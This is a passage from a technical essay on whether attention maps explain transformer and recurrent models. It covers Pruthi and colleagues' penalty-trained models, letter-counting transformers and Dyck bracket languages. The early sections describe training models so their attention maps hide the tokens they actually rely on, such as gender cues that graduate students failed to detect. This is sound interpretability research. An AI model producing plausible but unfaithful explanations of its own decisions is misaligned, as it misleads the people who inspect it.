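With ordinary training, the attention maps indicated the right token well. With the weaker penalty, that token still received about a quarter of the attention, roughly five times what uniform attention would give it. The stronger penalty is therefore the better test, and its clearest result is on reversal. There, the right token received only 0.01% of the attention, but accuracy was 99.8%, compared with 88.1% for uniform attention and 84.1% for no attention.

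The other two tasks provide weaker evidence. In bigram flipping, the model nearly solved the task without attention, reaching 96.4% accuracy. In copying, the stronger penalty reduced accuracy to 92.9%, slightly below the 93.8% for uniform attention. This copying result is an exception to Pruthi and colleagues' general statement that the manipulated models did better than those with uniform or no attention.

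They also tested translation from English to German, using an alignment program to estimate which source words corresponded to each target word. Even with ordinary training, only 20.6% of the attention fell on those words. The stronger penalty reduced this to 1.1% and lowered the translation score from 24.4 to 20.6 BLEU points (a measure of overlap with human translations). A model with uniform attention scored 18.5.

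### How the token still reached the decoder

Some of the manipulated maps were off by one or two positions from the right token. In a bidirectional GRU, the forward pass carries information about a token into the hidden state just after it, and the backward pass carries it into the state just before. The decoder could therefore attend to a neighbour and still retrieve the token. The map correctly showed which position the decoder drew on, and would mislead only a reader who assumed that the vector at a position represented just the token there.

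In other runs, all the attention went to the first hidden state. The backward pass has read the entire string when it reaches that state, so the state can carry information about all of it. These models resembled ones with no attention but performed better. In preliminary experiments, Pruthi and colleagues found a few models that beat the no-attention version even with attention switched off during testing. Attention had apparently helped these models during training, although they no longer needed it afterward.

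The route also depended on the random starting weights, as in Muşat's retrieval experiments. Two models with the same architecture, task and penalty could therefore have different attention maps.

Pruthi and colleagues examined the routes more directly in a task where the model had to tell from the pronouns whether a short biography was about a man or a woman. After training with the penalty, they set the attention weights on the pronouns to exactly zero. A bidirectional LSTM still classified more than 99% of the texts correctly, so the information must have reached the hidden states of other words before attention was applied. A simpler model, which attended directly to the word embeddings, fell to about 50%, the same as guessing, so it had still been relying on the tiny weights on the pronouns. Its pronoun embeddings had grown much longer during training, which made up for the small weights,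 as the long value vector did in the example with "the cats".

The same paper also tests a transformer, though on film reviews rather than strings. Pruthi and colleagues trained BERT to judge reviews to which they had added an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia. They blocked the exchange of information between the two parts and let only a special classification token attend to both. The forbidden tokens were those of the review, without which accuracy was about 50%. In one version, the penalty applied to the head with the largest attention mass on the review, because a low average across heads could mask one that still attended to it heavily. That mass fell from 96.2% to less than 0.01%, while accuracy fell only from 90.8% to 90.2%. BERT must still have used the review, but the paper doesn't trace how.

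People found some of the manipulated heatmaps convincing. Pruthi and colleagues showed three graduate students predictions of whether someone was a physician or a surgeon, with heatmaps of the words in that person's biography. All the models relied partly on gender, but the students thought it had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw the ordinary weights and none when they saw the manipulated ones. They rated the manipulated heatmaps almost as high as the ordinary ones (2.67 versus 3.00 out of 4) for how well they captured what drove the predictions. The study had only three participants, but it is a clear case of an explanation that is plausible without being faithful.

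### Do the string experiments answer the objection?

Pruthi and colleagues worked in parallel with Wiegreffe and Pinter, so they did not design the string tasks as a response to them. The experiments still meet Wiegreffe and Pinter's main demand, because one trained network produced the weights for all inputs and nobody replaced them afterwards. Attention was also clearly useful for reversal, so Wiegreffe and Pinter could not dismiss that task as they dismissed the news datasets. The penalty is no reason to reject the result either, since their own alternative models had a similar term in the training loss.

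In reversal, exactly one input token determines each output token, so a map that gives this token 0.01% of the attention is wrong if we read it as a list of the tokens that matter. We cannot defend the map as one of several valid explanations, as we might for a film review, where "waste" and another word could both be reasonable grounds for a negative score.

The experiments refute the general rule that a token with almost no attention has no influence on the answer. They don't show that ordinary training produces misleading attention maps. The ordinary models placed at least 94% of their attention on the right token in all three string tasks. Anyone relying on an attention map therefore needs to know how the model was trained, as Pruthi and colleagues point out.

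The other limitation is that much of this evidence comes from recurrent models. Jain and Wallace drew their main conclusions from bidirectional LSTMs, Serrano and Smith got their sentence-level results from hierarchical networks with recurrent encoders, Wiegreffe and Pinter used LSTMs, and the string models were GRUs. A recurrent encoder mixes neighbouring tokens before they reach the attention layer. Transformers with several layers also mix tokens, and Pruthi and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Brunner and colleagues that found a high degree of such mixing.

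The bracket-copying experiment partly fills this gap because it used transformers, and Wen and colleagues describe no penalty on their attention. But without an intervention, we can only infer that the information travelled through the residual stream. The string experiments give stronger evidence that the answer depended on a token with hardly any attention weight, though only in recurrent networks trained with a special objective.

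### The dispute since then

One response is to remove the part of the attention weights that has no effect. Two different attention matrices $A_1$ and $A_2$ can give the same mixture of vectors, $A_1 T = A_2 T$, where each row of $T$ is the vector that one token contributes. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) therefore discards whatever can be added to the weights without changing the mixture or the sum of each row. Any two attention matrices with the same mixture then reduce to the same "efficient attention".

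This would work well for the imaginary copying model with $W_V = 0$. All its value vectors are zero, so every set of weights gives the same mixture. The efficient attention is therefore uniform, and the misleading map would disappear. But two sets of weights can produce different mixtures and still lead to the same prediction, as the formula for the two-way classifier shows, and the method treats these sets as different. If no change to the weights preserves the mixture, the method removes nothing. It also does not detect when a vector contains information from a neighbouring token, so it would not correct the maps that were off by one or two positions in the string tasks.

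By January 2026, Kadem and Zheng were treating the dispute as largely settled. In their review, they use attention maps to form hypotheses about a model and interventions on heads to test them. They reject both the wholesale dismissal of attention and its uncritical acceptance. They credit Wiegreffe and Pinter with arguing that causal intervention is necessary, but Wiegreffe and Pinter did not go that far in their 2019 paper. They proposed several tests and argued that whether attention explains a model depends on if one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one.

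A single review doesn't establish a consensus, but some recent work follows the same approach. For example, the June 2026 experiment on looking up a bit by its address identified the deciding bit by flipping it, after the attention map did not show it.

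## Counting letters: attention or the feed-forward layer can do the counting

Counting letters requires information from every position in a string, unlike copying the string position by position, which requires only the letter at each position. In the histogram task, a model receives a string and must output, at each position, how many times that position's letter occurs in the string. For the input [A, B, D, D, B, B], the correct output is [1, 3, 2, 2, 3, 3]. Most of the models below can attend to later letters as well as earlier ones, so the sum in the softmax runs over the entire string.

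*Counting in Small Transformers* (Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová, 2025) describes two methods that can count letters perfectly. In relation-based counting, the model compares each letter with all the others and adds up the matches, as a programmer might. If a transformer did this in its attention layer, we would expect each letter's attention weight to go to the letters equal to it. In inventory-based counting, attention only pools the letters, and the feed-forward layer then picks out the right count, using one neuron for each letter of the alphabet. A neuron here is one entry of the vector $\max(0, xW_1 + b_1)$ inside the feed-forward layer.

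### Counting the Bs by hand

Suppose each letter's vector has a 1 in its own place, so that A is (1, 0, 0), B is (0, 1, 0) and D is (0, 0, 1), and that $W_V$ and $W_O$ leave vectors unchanged. We want the count at one of the Bs, where the residual stream starts as (0, 1, 0).

With uniform attention, each of the six letters gets a weight of 1/6, and the head's output is the average of their vectors. Adding it to the residual stream gives

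$$(0,\,1,\,0) + \left(\tfrac{1}{6},\,\tfrac{3}{6},\,\tfrac{2}{6}\right) = \left(\tfrac{1}{6},\,1+\tfrac{3}{6},\,\tfrac{2}{6}\right)$$

The feed-forward layer has one neuron per letter, which subtracts 1 from that letter's entry and replaces a negative result with zero. This leaves (0, 3/6, 0), and multiplying by the string's length gives 3. At a D, the same average would leave (0, 0, 2/6), because the residual stream there adds the extra 1 to the entry for D.

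This model's attention map is the same for every six-letter string. It correctly shows that the head weights all positions equally, but it doesn't show how the feed-forward layer compares the letters.

Now suppose the head attends only to equal letters. At a B, each of the three Bs gets a weight of 1/3, and their mixture is (0, 1, 0). If the string had only one B, that B would get a weight of 1, and the mixture would be the same. After the addition, the feed-forward layer receives (0, 2, 0) in both cases, so it can't recover the count. This heatmap looks the most like counting because a reader can count three dark squares in it, but the head passes on only the mixture, not the weights that produced it.

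A start token solves this problem. Give it a vector with a 1 in a fourth place, and let each position attend equally to the start token and to all letters equal to its own. At a B, four tokens now share the attention, and each gets 1/4. The mixture is three quarters B and one quarter start token. For a letter that occurs $k$ times, the weight on the start token is

$$\frac{1}{1+k}$$

so the token without any content of its own carries the answer. (In other models, a start token can receive heavy attention and contribute nothing.)

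One neuron is enough to read this weight, whatever the letter. Let $x$ be the weight on the start token and $t_c = 1/(1+c)$ the weight that belongs to the count $c$. The model can give each possible count the score

$$2t_c x - t_c^2 = x^2 - (x - t_c)^2$$

The count whose $t_c$ is closest to $x$ then gets the highest score. Each score on the left-hand side is a fixed multiple of $x$ plus a constant, which is the only kind of function that the last step of a feed-forward layer can compute from one neuron.

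The solution that attends only to equal letters fails because it gives the other letters no weight. Suppose instead that equal letters score 1 and all others score 0, so the exponentials are about 2.72 and 1. At a B, the three Bs together receive $3e/(3e+3)$, or about 0.73, of the attention. This share grows with the count, and a feed-forward layer with one neuron per letter can use it much as it used the average.

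The table shows the information available to the feed-forward layer in each case. The first three result columns give the current letter's total share of the attention, and the last gives the start token's weight.

| Letter | Count | Uniform attention | Only equal letters | Mostly equal letters | Equal letters and start token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/6 | 1 | 0.35 | 1/2 |
| D | 2 | 2/6 | 1 | 0.58 | 1/3 |
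| B | 3 | 3/6 | 1 | 0.73 | 1/4 |

### The same map for a different question

A uniform attention map doesn't even identify the task. Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, construct a transformer that outputs the count of the most frequent letter in a string. They set the query matrix $W_Q$ to zero, which makes all scores zero and the attention uniform on every input. A feed-forward layer then takes the largest entry of the average. (The proof treats the average as a sum, which makes no difference if all strings have the same length.)

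On [A, B, D, D, B, B], this model and the histogram model with uniform attention have identical attention maps, but at a D the histogram model outputs 2 and this model outputs 3. The two algorithms differ only in their feed-forward layers.

The construction needs many neurons, because their number grows with the square of the alphabet size. Yehudai and colleagues mention an alternative with two attention layers, in which the first layer counts each letter and the second attends to the letter with the largest count. The second layer's attention map would then show the most frequent letter. Whether the answer is visible in the attention weights thus depends on which component takes the maximum.

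Yehudai and colleagues also point out a limit of averaging. Writing a string twice in a row doubles every count but leaves the average unchanged. A layer without positional information therefore gives the same output for both strings, so it can't count correctly when the length varies. A single start token avoids this problem because it isn't repeated with the string. At a B in the doubled example, the start token's weight falls from 1/4 to 1/7, as the formula requires for six Bs.

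A marker on the last position can serve the same purpose. To count how often the last letter occurs, Yehudai and colleagues let that letter attend almost only to occurrences of the same letter, itself included, and add a tag to its own value vector. If the letter occurs three times, the tag gets a weight of about 1/3. The count survives because the tagged vector differs from those of the other equal letters. But the attention map looks like that of the failed solution above, so the map alone does not show which solution is in use.

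Their model has to convert 1/3 into the number 3 itself, which requires neurons in proportion to the string's length. The start-token solution avoids this requirement by giving each possible count its own score.

### Which solutions each architecture can learn

Behrens and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on strings of 10 letters from an alphabet of 32. The models received no positional information, since the order of the letters doesn't affect the counts. For each architecture, the researchers varied the embedding size and the number of hidden neurons from 1 to 128 and trained five models for every combination. They also constructed weights by hand to prove that certain sizes are large enough.

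With an embedding size of at least 32, the letters' vectors can all be at right angles to each other, so the letters' counts don't interfere. The table shows how many hidden neurons are enough for perfect accuracy at these embedding sizes.

| How the model sets its attention weights | Start token | Hidden neurons | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned once, the same for every input | No | 32 | Inventory-based |
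| Queries and keys, with softmax | No | 32 | Inventory-based |
| Queries and keys, with softmax | Yes | 1 | Relation-based |
| Queries and keys, without softmax | Optional | 1 | Relation-based |

The training results largely agreed with these constructions. Models with a start token reached or came close to 100% accuracy when the embedding size exceeded 32. Models with softmax and no start token also needed about as many hidden neurons as there were letters. Behrens and colleagues at first found this surprising, because queries and keys are well suited to comparing letters.

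The last row of the table shows that the softmax causes the difficulty. Without it, the weights don't have to add up to 1, so a head can give each of three Bs a weight of 1. The mixture is then three times B's vector instead of just B's vector. If all the letters' vectors also share a direction, a single neuron can obtain the count of any letter by measuring the mixture's length along that direction.

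Training also produced almost perfect models with embeddings smaller than 32. Some letters' vectors must then overlap, which distorts the counts slightly. But the answer has to be a whole number, so the model can still get it right despite a small error. For models with softmax, Behrens and colleagues calculate that an embedding size of 7 can be enough, because the softmax can reduce the weights on unequal letters almost to zero.

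The margin for such errors is smaller in longer strings. Yehudai and colleagues trained transformers to count in strings of 50 to 200 tokens, and the error grew steadily as the alphabet became larger than the embedding size. Larger embeddings and extra layers and heads delayed this increase but did not prevent it. Behrens and colleagues also found much lower accuracy at length 30 than at length 10 with the same amount of training.

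### Low weight on the letters that count

The models that Behrens and colleagues examined most closely had very different attention maps, although all of them were almost always right. One used softmax and a start token, with an embedding size of 45 and only two hidden neurons. It was the best of their two-neuron models, with an accuracy of 99.9%. Its weight on the start token varied with the count, as in the solution worked out by hand. But it gave low weights to equal letters and high weights to different ones, the reverse of that solution.

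An extreme version shows why this works. Suppose that each position attends equally to the start token and to all letters *different* from its own, and gives no weight to equal letters. In a string of length $L$, the start token's weight is then

$$\frac{1}{1 + L - k}$$

For [A, B, D, D, B, B], this gives 1/6 at the A, 1/5 at the Ds and 1/4 at the Bs. The weight rises with the count here and fell with it in the solution by hand, but either relationship is enough to tell the counts apart. The formula depends on the length of the string, which is not a problem in this experiment because all the strings were equally long.

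At a B in the extreme version, the heatmap would have dark squares for the start token, the A and the two Ds, and white squares for all three Bs. The Bs still affect the answer, though a reader of the heatmap might conclude otherwise. Replacing one of the other Bs with an A would reduce the start token's weight from 1/4 to 1/5 and the answer from 3 to 2. Replacing a D with an A would change nothing, although the D has as much weight as any other token. The model computes the number of Bs from the start token's weight, which falls as the number of other letters rises.

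In the trained model, the attention weights on equal letters were low but not zero. To test what the feed-forward layer used, Behrens and colleagues bypassed the attention layer and gave the feed-forward layer artificial mixtures. Each mixture contained the embedding of the letter B, as the residual stream would supply it, and a blend of the start token and another letter. The predicted count changed with the proportion of the start token, and the proportions measured on a real string fell in the ranges that gave the correct counts. Tests with other letters gave similar results. These results support the claim that the start token's contribution determines the answer.

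The map also gives a correct clue to the method, since it shows that attention distinguishes identical letters from different ones. A reader would go wrong only by assuming that the model counts the letters that get high weights.

### Attention to equal letters without a start token

Another model, with softmax but no start token, had 32 hidden neurons and an embedding size of 32, and it reached 99.47% accuracy. Its attention map had higher weights on equal letters, as one would expect from a model that compares letters in its attention layer.

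The attention map showed a real comparison, but the feed-forward layer still needed separate information about each letter. Behrens and colleagues fed the layer blends of B, C and D, and added one of the three letters again, as the residual stream would. The prediction depended mainly on the added letter's share of the blend and only weakly on the shares of the other two. So the layer used the current letter to select the relevant share, as in the solution with uniform attention, rather than simply reading one number that had the same meaning for every letter.

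A third model learned one set of attention weights during training and used it for every input. With softmax, an embedding size of 64 and 64 hidden neurons, it reached 100% accuracy. Each position gave a weight of about 0.16 to itself and about 0.09 to every other position. The same test of the feed-forward layer gave the same result.

In this map, the diagonal stands out, but it is of little use for counting. If a letter occurs $k$ times, its total share of the attention is roughly

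$$0.16 + 0.09\,(k-1)$$

The 0.16 is the same for every count. The differences between counts come from the weights of 0.09, which form a plain background on the heatmap. Keeping only the strongest weight in each row would discard the weights the model needs for counting.

As in the string experiments, accurate answers on new strings imply that the letters to be counted influenced the output, even where they had little weight in the attention map. But Behrens and colleagues describe only one map of each kind in detail, and the start-token model was the best of its group, so other training runs may produce different maps.

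A model's size does not always show which counting method it uses. An architecture that can count with one neuron can also use the inventory-based method if it has 32 neurons. Behrens and colleagues analysed the $W_1$ matrices of such models and could not determine which method the models used, or whether they combined the two.

### Two maps in the same architecture

The models above differ in both architecture and attention maps, but a single architecture can also learn different solutions, as in Muşat's retrieval experiments. Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024) found two solutions to the histogram task in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*. In an appendix, they trained a transformer with one attention layer and one feed-forward layer on strings of 15 letters from an alphabet of 15. This model did receive positional information.

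Before training, Cui and colleagues set part of the weights to zero and kept them there. In one version, this removed positional information, and in the other it removed information about the letters. (The second version must still have received the letters by some route, or it could not have counted them.) Both versions reached a test accuracy close to 100%, but they counted differently:

- In the semantic solution, identical letters gave each other more weight, so the map changed with the string.
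- In the positional solution, the map was almost the same for every string and had most of its weight on the diagonal. The head pooled the other letters evenly, and the feed-forward layer did the counting.

The researchers then unfroze the weights and continued training. The weights changed only slightly, and each model kept its type of attention. Both solutions were therefore stable or nearly stable in the same unrestricted architecture.

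The experiment doesn't show which solution ordinary training would reach, because the frozen weights steered each model towards one of them. The main part of the paper offers a partial answer for a much simpler attention layer, trained to imitate another layer whose weights depend partly on position and partly on content. For inputs of two tokens, Cui and colleagues calculated which solution fits the training data best. The positional solution fit best with little data, and the semantic one fit best above a certain amount. However, when they trained the layer from random starting weights, it could reach either solution or get stuck in a different one.

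The calculation also doesn't carry over directly to the histogram task. In the simple model, the semantic solution eventually predicts more accurately because the target depends on the content of the tokens. In the histogram task, the feed-forward layer can compensate for attention that ignores the letters, so both solutions can be almost perfect.

### A readable map of a different step

On another version of the histogram task, one layer had a readable attention map across repeated runs. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, gave a transformer 16 symbols from an alphabet of 12, followed by a separator. The model then had to produce the 16 counts one after another. It had two layers with one head each, and every position could attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

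The first layer's attention map was roughly diagonal. The model attended to the first symbol when producing the first count, to the second symbol when producing the second, and so on. Gopalani and Hu analysed only this layer because its map was the most consistent and the easiest to interpret across runs.

The format of the task helps explain the pattern. In the models of Behrens and colleagues, each count appears at the position of the letter itself, so the residual stream there already contains the letter. Here, the model produces the counts after the separator, where the residual stream doesn't initially contain the symbol to be counted. Some attention head has to fetch that symbol, as in a lookup task. The first layer's attention map is readable because it appears to show this lookup.

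The lookup identifies the symbol but doesn't count it. A head that put all its weight on the third symbol would copy that symbol's identity, but no information about how often it occurs elsewhere. The model must get the count some other way, perhaps from the second layer, but Gopalani and Hu don't trace how. Their diagonal also works differently from the one in Cui and colleagues' positional solution, which connects each letter to itself, where the letter is already in place.

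The paper is mainly about how such maps develop. On several tasks, the error hardly changed for a long time and then fell suddenly. During this plateau on the histogram task, almost all outputs repeated the same number. To track the attention map, Gopalani and Hu measured the fraction of attention weight on the positions they expected the trained model to use. In their main task, this fraction began to rise before the error dropped.

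In that task, each output is the sum of two neighbouring numbers in the input, with 17 subtracted if the sum is 17 or more, so the two relevant positions are known in advance. Most of the models used no softmax, so their weights could be negative and didn't have to add up to 1. Gopalani and Hu multiplied the weights on the relevant positions by a constant during training. A factor of 10 made the model learn faster, and factors of 0.5 and 0.2 made it learn more slowly.

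They also started some models with the embeddings, queries and keys of a model that had already learned the task. The remaining parts then learned much faster, without a significant plateau. Starting with a trained feed-forward layer had no such effect. The interventions show that finding the right attention weights was a large part of what the model had to learn for this task.

Gopalani and Hu did not report these interventions for the histogram task, where it would be harder to say which weights are right. Their measure for that task covers only the first layer and the diagonal pattern, so it tracks how well the model finds the symbol to count, and a model could score highly without a method for counting.

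## Closing brackets: what a correct model needs from its attention

Counting a letter requires information from the whole string, but closing a bracket depends only on the most recent bracket still open. The task resembles a lookup, so one would expect an attention heatmap with a dark square on that bracket. Researchers have built transformers with this pattern by hand and found it in trained ones. Wen and colleagues then proved that a model can be correct without it, and derived a condition that certain correct models must satisfy.

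### Dyck languages as a stand-in for syntax

A Dyck language is the set of correctly nested strings of brackets, with any number $k$ of bracket types. The nesting depth at a position is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets, counted up to and including that position. A closing bracket always has a depth one lower than its partner. For example, the depths in "[()]" are 1, 2, 1 and 0. A bounded Dyck language contains only the strings whose depth never exceeds a limit $D$.

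The model receives the beginning of such a string and predicts the next bracket. An opening bracket of any type can follow if the depth is below $D$. A closing bracket can follow only if it matches the most recent bracket still open.

Nested brackets resemble nested clauses. In "The dogs that the cat chases run", the plural noun "dogs" needs the plural verb "run", and between them the singular "cat" needs "chases". If a plural noun opens a round bracket, a singular noun opens a square one and each verb closes its subject's bracket, the sentence becomes "([])". Many simple models of grammar are context-free languages, and Chomsky and Schützenberger proved in 1959 that any context-free language can be obtained from a Dyck language by filtering its strings with a simpler kind of rule and replacing symbols.

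Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, argue that the bounded version is more realistic, since clauses embedded in the middle of other clauses rarely go more than three levels deep. Michael Hahn proved in 2020 that transformers whose heads attend to only one position at a time can't recognize Dyck languages of unlimited depth, even with a single type of bracket, but Yao and colleagues showed that such transformers can recognize the bounded languages.

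### The stack-like pattern

A parser that keeps the open brackets on a stack needs only the top one to determine which closing bracket can come next. A head has a stack-like pattern if it attends to this top bracket at every position. In this pattern, an opening bracket attends to itself, because it has just become the top of the stack, and a closing bracket attends to the most recent bracket still open after its own pair is closed.

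Yao and colleagues constructed a two-layer transformer that works this way. In the first layer, one head has uniform attention and averages a value of $+1$ for every opening bracket and $-1$ for every closing one. At position $i$ the average is the depth divided by $i$. The feed-forward layer, with the help of a rescaling step, converts this into a vector $\delta_i$ of length 1 whose direction depends only on the depth. The second layer then scores each earlier position $j$ by

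$$20D^2\,(\delta_i \cdot \delta_j) + 2o_j + \frac{j}{n}$$

where $o_j$ is 1 for an opening bracket or the start token and 0 for a closing bracket, and $n$ is the length of the string. The three terms have separate jobs:

- The first is largest when the two depths are equal, and any other depth costs more than 2 points.
- The second adds 2 points for opening brackets.
- The third is never more than 1, so it only decides between opening brackets at the right depth, in favour of the latest.

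In the string "()([]", the depths after each bracket are 1, 0, 1, 2 and 1, so at the final "]" the head's target is an opening bracket at depth 1. Both round opening brackets qualify, and the position term selects the second, which is still open. The next closing bracket must therefore be ")". If no bracket is open, the depth is 0 and the head attends to the start token, which represents an empty stack.

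This head uses hard attention, which gives all the weight to the position with the highest score. A softmax can approximate this if the scores are far enough apart, but the position term separates neighbouring positions by only $1/n$, so the scores must be multiplied by a larger factor for longer strings.

The construction proves that a transformer with stack-like attention can solve the task, but not that every correct transformer has such attention. The same paper contains another solution, a network with $D+1$ layers in which each bracket attends to the nearest unmatched brackets on its left and right. The innermost pairs match first, and later layers skip them and match the pairs around them. This network recognizes whether a complete string is correct, and the paper also adapts it to predict the next bracket. Its attention maps would look quite different from those of the two-layer network.

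Yao and colleagues also trained transformers on bounded Dyck languages. With eight bracket types and a depth limit of 10, they trained on strings of up to 700 tokens and tested on strings of 701 to 1,400. Models that received the position as a single, steadily growing number remained almost perfect on the longer strings, while models using either of two standard position encodings did not. This fits the construction, which uses the same kind of position number, but accuracy alone doesn't show that the trained models followed it.

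### Stack-like maps in trained models

Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020) provided the evidence from attention maps in *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?* They trained transformers with two layers and four heads per layer on 32,000 strings of up to 50 brackets, one version with a start token and one without. They counted a string as correct only if the model predicted the full set of possible next brackets at every position.

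The start token made a large difference on longer strings. On strings of 76 to 100 tokens with two types of brackets, the version with a start token got 93.3% right, while the version without one got 14.5%. At 102 to 126 tokens, accuracy fell to 58.8% with the start token, and the version without it failed almost completely.

The second-layer maps of the version with a start token were easy to interpret. Nearly all of each bracket's weight fell on one token, either the most recent open bracket or the start token. To measure this, Ebrahimi and colleagues compared the maps with a stack. They called a map compatible if, for every closing bracket that left some other bracket open, at least one head put its largest weight on the correct bracket. The maps were compatible for all strings of the lengths used in training and for a high proportion of longer ones. Across string lengths, compatibility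 correlated with accuracy at about 0.9 or more.

Ebrahimi and colleagues concluded from this that the network performs computations similar to those of a stack-based parser. The correlation is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it may seem, because longer strings could make both the map and the prediction worse without one causing the other. Ebrahimi and colleagues report no intervention on the heads.

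Their other model, which had no start token, shows that the task does not require the full stack-like attention pattern. On strings of 40 to 50 brackets of two types, it had almost no compatible maps, yet its accuracy was close to perfect. Some of these maps may still have been partly stack-like, because the measure disqualifies a string for a single misplaced maximum.

### What the first layer passes on

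Wen and colleagues asked which attention weights are compatible with perfect prediction. They studied transformers with two layers and one head per layer, and made the strong assumption that the first layer is "minimal", meaning that its output vector at each bracket depends only on that bracket's type and depth. Two round opening brackets at depth 1 therefore have the same vector wherever they stand in the string. The first layer may compute this information in any way, and the theorem concerns the attention in the second layer.

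The assumption rules out the exact stack-like pattern for some strings. In "()([]", both round opening brackets have depth 1, so the second layer computes the same key for both and must give them equal weight, although only the second is still open. Wen and colleagues cite the first layer of the hand-built network as an example of a minimal first layer, but it also passes on the position, which the network's second layer needs in order to choose the later bracket.

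Searching among the restricted models can establish that alternatives to the stack-like pattern exist, even though these models can't always produce that pattern. A model that can also use positions can ignore them, so every solution available to the restricted models is also available to the larger class.

Besides the minimal first layer, the theorem requires a particular form of layer normalization, a rescaling step that real transformers use. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry, then divides the resulting vector by its length. The model applies this step to the head's output before adding the residual stream, so only the direction of that output reaches the feed-forward layer.

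### The balance condition

Write $e^{\mathrm{open}}_{t,d}$ for the vector that the first layer produces at an opening bracket of type $t$ and depth $d$. Its closing partner has depth $d-1$, so the vector there is $e^{\mathrm{close}}_{t,d-1}$. The balance condition is

$$\left(e^{\mathrm{open}}_{t,d} - e^{\mathrm{close}}_{t,d-1}\right)^{\top} W_K^{\top} W_Q \left(e^{\mathrm{close}}_{t_1,d_1} - e^{\mathrm{close}}_{t_2,d_2}\right) = 0$$

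Here $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the query and key matrices of the second layer. The first parenthesis contains the two members of a matched pair, which supply the keys. The second contains two closing brackets that each leave at least one bracket open, which supply the queries. The equation must hold for every type and depth of the pair and for every choice of the two closing brackets.

Multiplying out the product gives four attention scores. The condition requires the difference between the score of the opening member of a pair and the score of its partner to be the same whichever closing bracket supplies the query. The scores can change from one query to the next, as long as both members' scores change by the same amount.

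The pair can cancel at every closing bracket if the gap between its two scores is constant. Suppose the exponentials of the scores are 6 and 3 at one closing bracket and 2 and 1 at another, so their ratio is 2 at both. If the opening bracket has the value vector $v$ and its partner has $-2v$, the pair contributes $6v - 3 \cdot 2v = 0$ at the first closing bracket and $2v - 2v = 0$ at the second. The softmax divides both exponentials by the same sum, so the contributions still cancel. If the exponentials at the second closing bracket were 3 and 1, the pair would contribute $3v - 2v = v$ there, and no nonzero value vectors would cancel at both closing brackets.

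Theorem 1 states that this condition is both necessary and sufficient, though the two halves have different assumptions:

- It is necessary for optimal predictions at every string length, provided that the value vectors do not vanish when layer normalization subtracts the mean.
- It is sufficient in the sense that one can complete the model. Given queries and keys that satisfy the condition, and first-layer vectors that are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), there are value vectors and a feed-forward network that make the predictions optimal.

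The feed-forward network in the second half has six layers rather than the usual two. A balanced attention map therefore does not guarantee that a particular model is correct, because the model's values and feed-forward layer also have to fit. Balance is also not necessary in every transformer. In the hand-built network with stack-like attention, the gap between the scores of a pair varies with the depth of the closing bracket that supplies the query. This does not contradict the necessity result, because that network uses positions and hard attention to give matched pairs no weight at all.

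### Why matched pairs must cancel

The proof that balance is necessary resembles the pumping lemma, a standard argument about formal languages in which one repeats part of a string any number of times. Matched pairs suit this because inserting them never changes which bracket must close next.

Start with a string that ends in a closing bracket and still has at least one bracket open. Let $v$ be the sum of the value vectors at its last position, each multiplied by the exponential of its score. Now insert $\beta$ copies of some matched pair, and let $s$ be what one copy adds to the sum. The head's output then points in the direction of

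$$v + \beta s$$

and layer normalization turns this into a vector of length 1. If $s$ is not zero, the second term eventually overwhelms the first.

Suppose that $v$ is $(1, 0)$ when a round bracket is open and $(-1, 0)$ when a square one is, and that each pair adds $s = (0, 0.1)$. With 10 pairs, the sums are $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, which layer normalization turns into about $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(-0.71, 0.71)$. (We can ignore the subtraction of the mean here.) These are easy to tell apart, but with 1,000 pairs the normalized vectors are about $(0.01, 1)$ and $(-0.01, 1)$.

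As the number of pairs grows, both vectors approach $(0, 1)$. The feed-forward network is continuous, so its outputs for the two strings must also approach each other. But the correct prediction is always a round bracket for one string and a square bracket for the other. A model that is optimal at every length must therefore have $s = 0$ for every kind of pair.

The balance condition follows in one more step. For two weighted value vectors to add up to zero, they must point in opposite directions, and their lengths must make up for the difference in attention. If $v_{\mathrm{open}}$ and $v_{\mathrm{close}}$ are the value vectors of the pair after subtraction of the mean, then

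$$\text{score of the opening bracket} - \text{score of its partner} = \ln \frac{\lVert v_{\mathrm{close}} \rVert}{\lVert v_{\mathrm{open}} \rVert}$$

Nothing on the right-hand side depends on the bracket that supplies the query, so the gap on the left can't depend on it either.

### How much freedom remains

In the slides for their paper, Wen and colleagues call balance "a very weak constraint on the attention patterns". A language with two types of brackets and a depth limit of 4 illustrates this. It has eight kinds of matched pairs, so 16 kinds of brackets can supply a key. Six kinds of closing brackets leave another bracket open and can supply the query, which makes 96 attention scores. For each kind of pair, the gap between the two brackets' scores has to be the same for all six queries, which takes five equations. Balance therefore imposes 40 equations and leaves 56 scores free, assuming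 that the first-layer vectors are linearly independent and the queries and keys have enough entries.

One way to use this freedom is to choose any scores for the opening brackets and then adjust the scores of their partners. Attention from opening brackets is unrestricted, because after "(" the next closing bracket can only be ")", and the residual stream already contains the "(", as in the task of copying brackets. The condition also does not apply to closing brackets that leave nothing open, because no closing bracket can follow them.

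A balanced map can give most of its weight to tokens that have no combined effect. Consider the string "[()" with a start token in front. Suppose the exponentials are 9 for a pair that opens at depth 2 and 1 for everything else, regardless of the query. At the last position, the round brackets get a weight of 0.45 each, while the "[" and the start token get 0.05 each. If the round brackets have opposite value vectors of equal length and the start token's value is zero, only the contribution of the "[" is left. It is small, but layer normalization restores it to full length. The heatmap would show 90% of the attention on the round brackets, even though the "[" decides the answer with only 5%.

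### Solving the task with uniform attention

Uniform attention satisfies the balance condition because all scores are equal, so every gap is zero. Wen and colleagues conclude in a corollary that a two-layer transformer with uniform attention in both layers can predict the next bracket correctly in strings of any length. It needs no position information beyond the rule that each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

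The next closing bracket must be "]" for the string "[()" and ")" for the string "([]". Each string has a start token in front, so the last position sees four tokens. In both layers, it gives each of them a weight of 1/4.

The first layer computes the depth. An opening bracket has the value $(1, 0)$, a closing bracket has $(-1, 0)$, and the start token has $(0, 1)$. At the last position of either string, the average is

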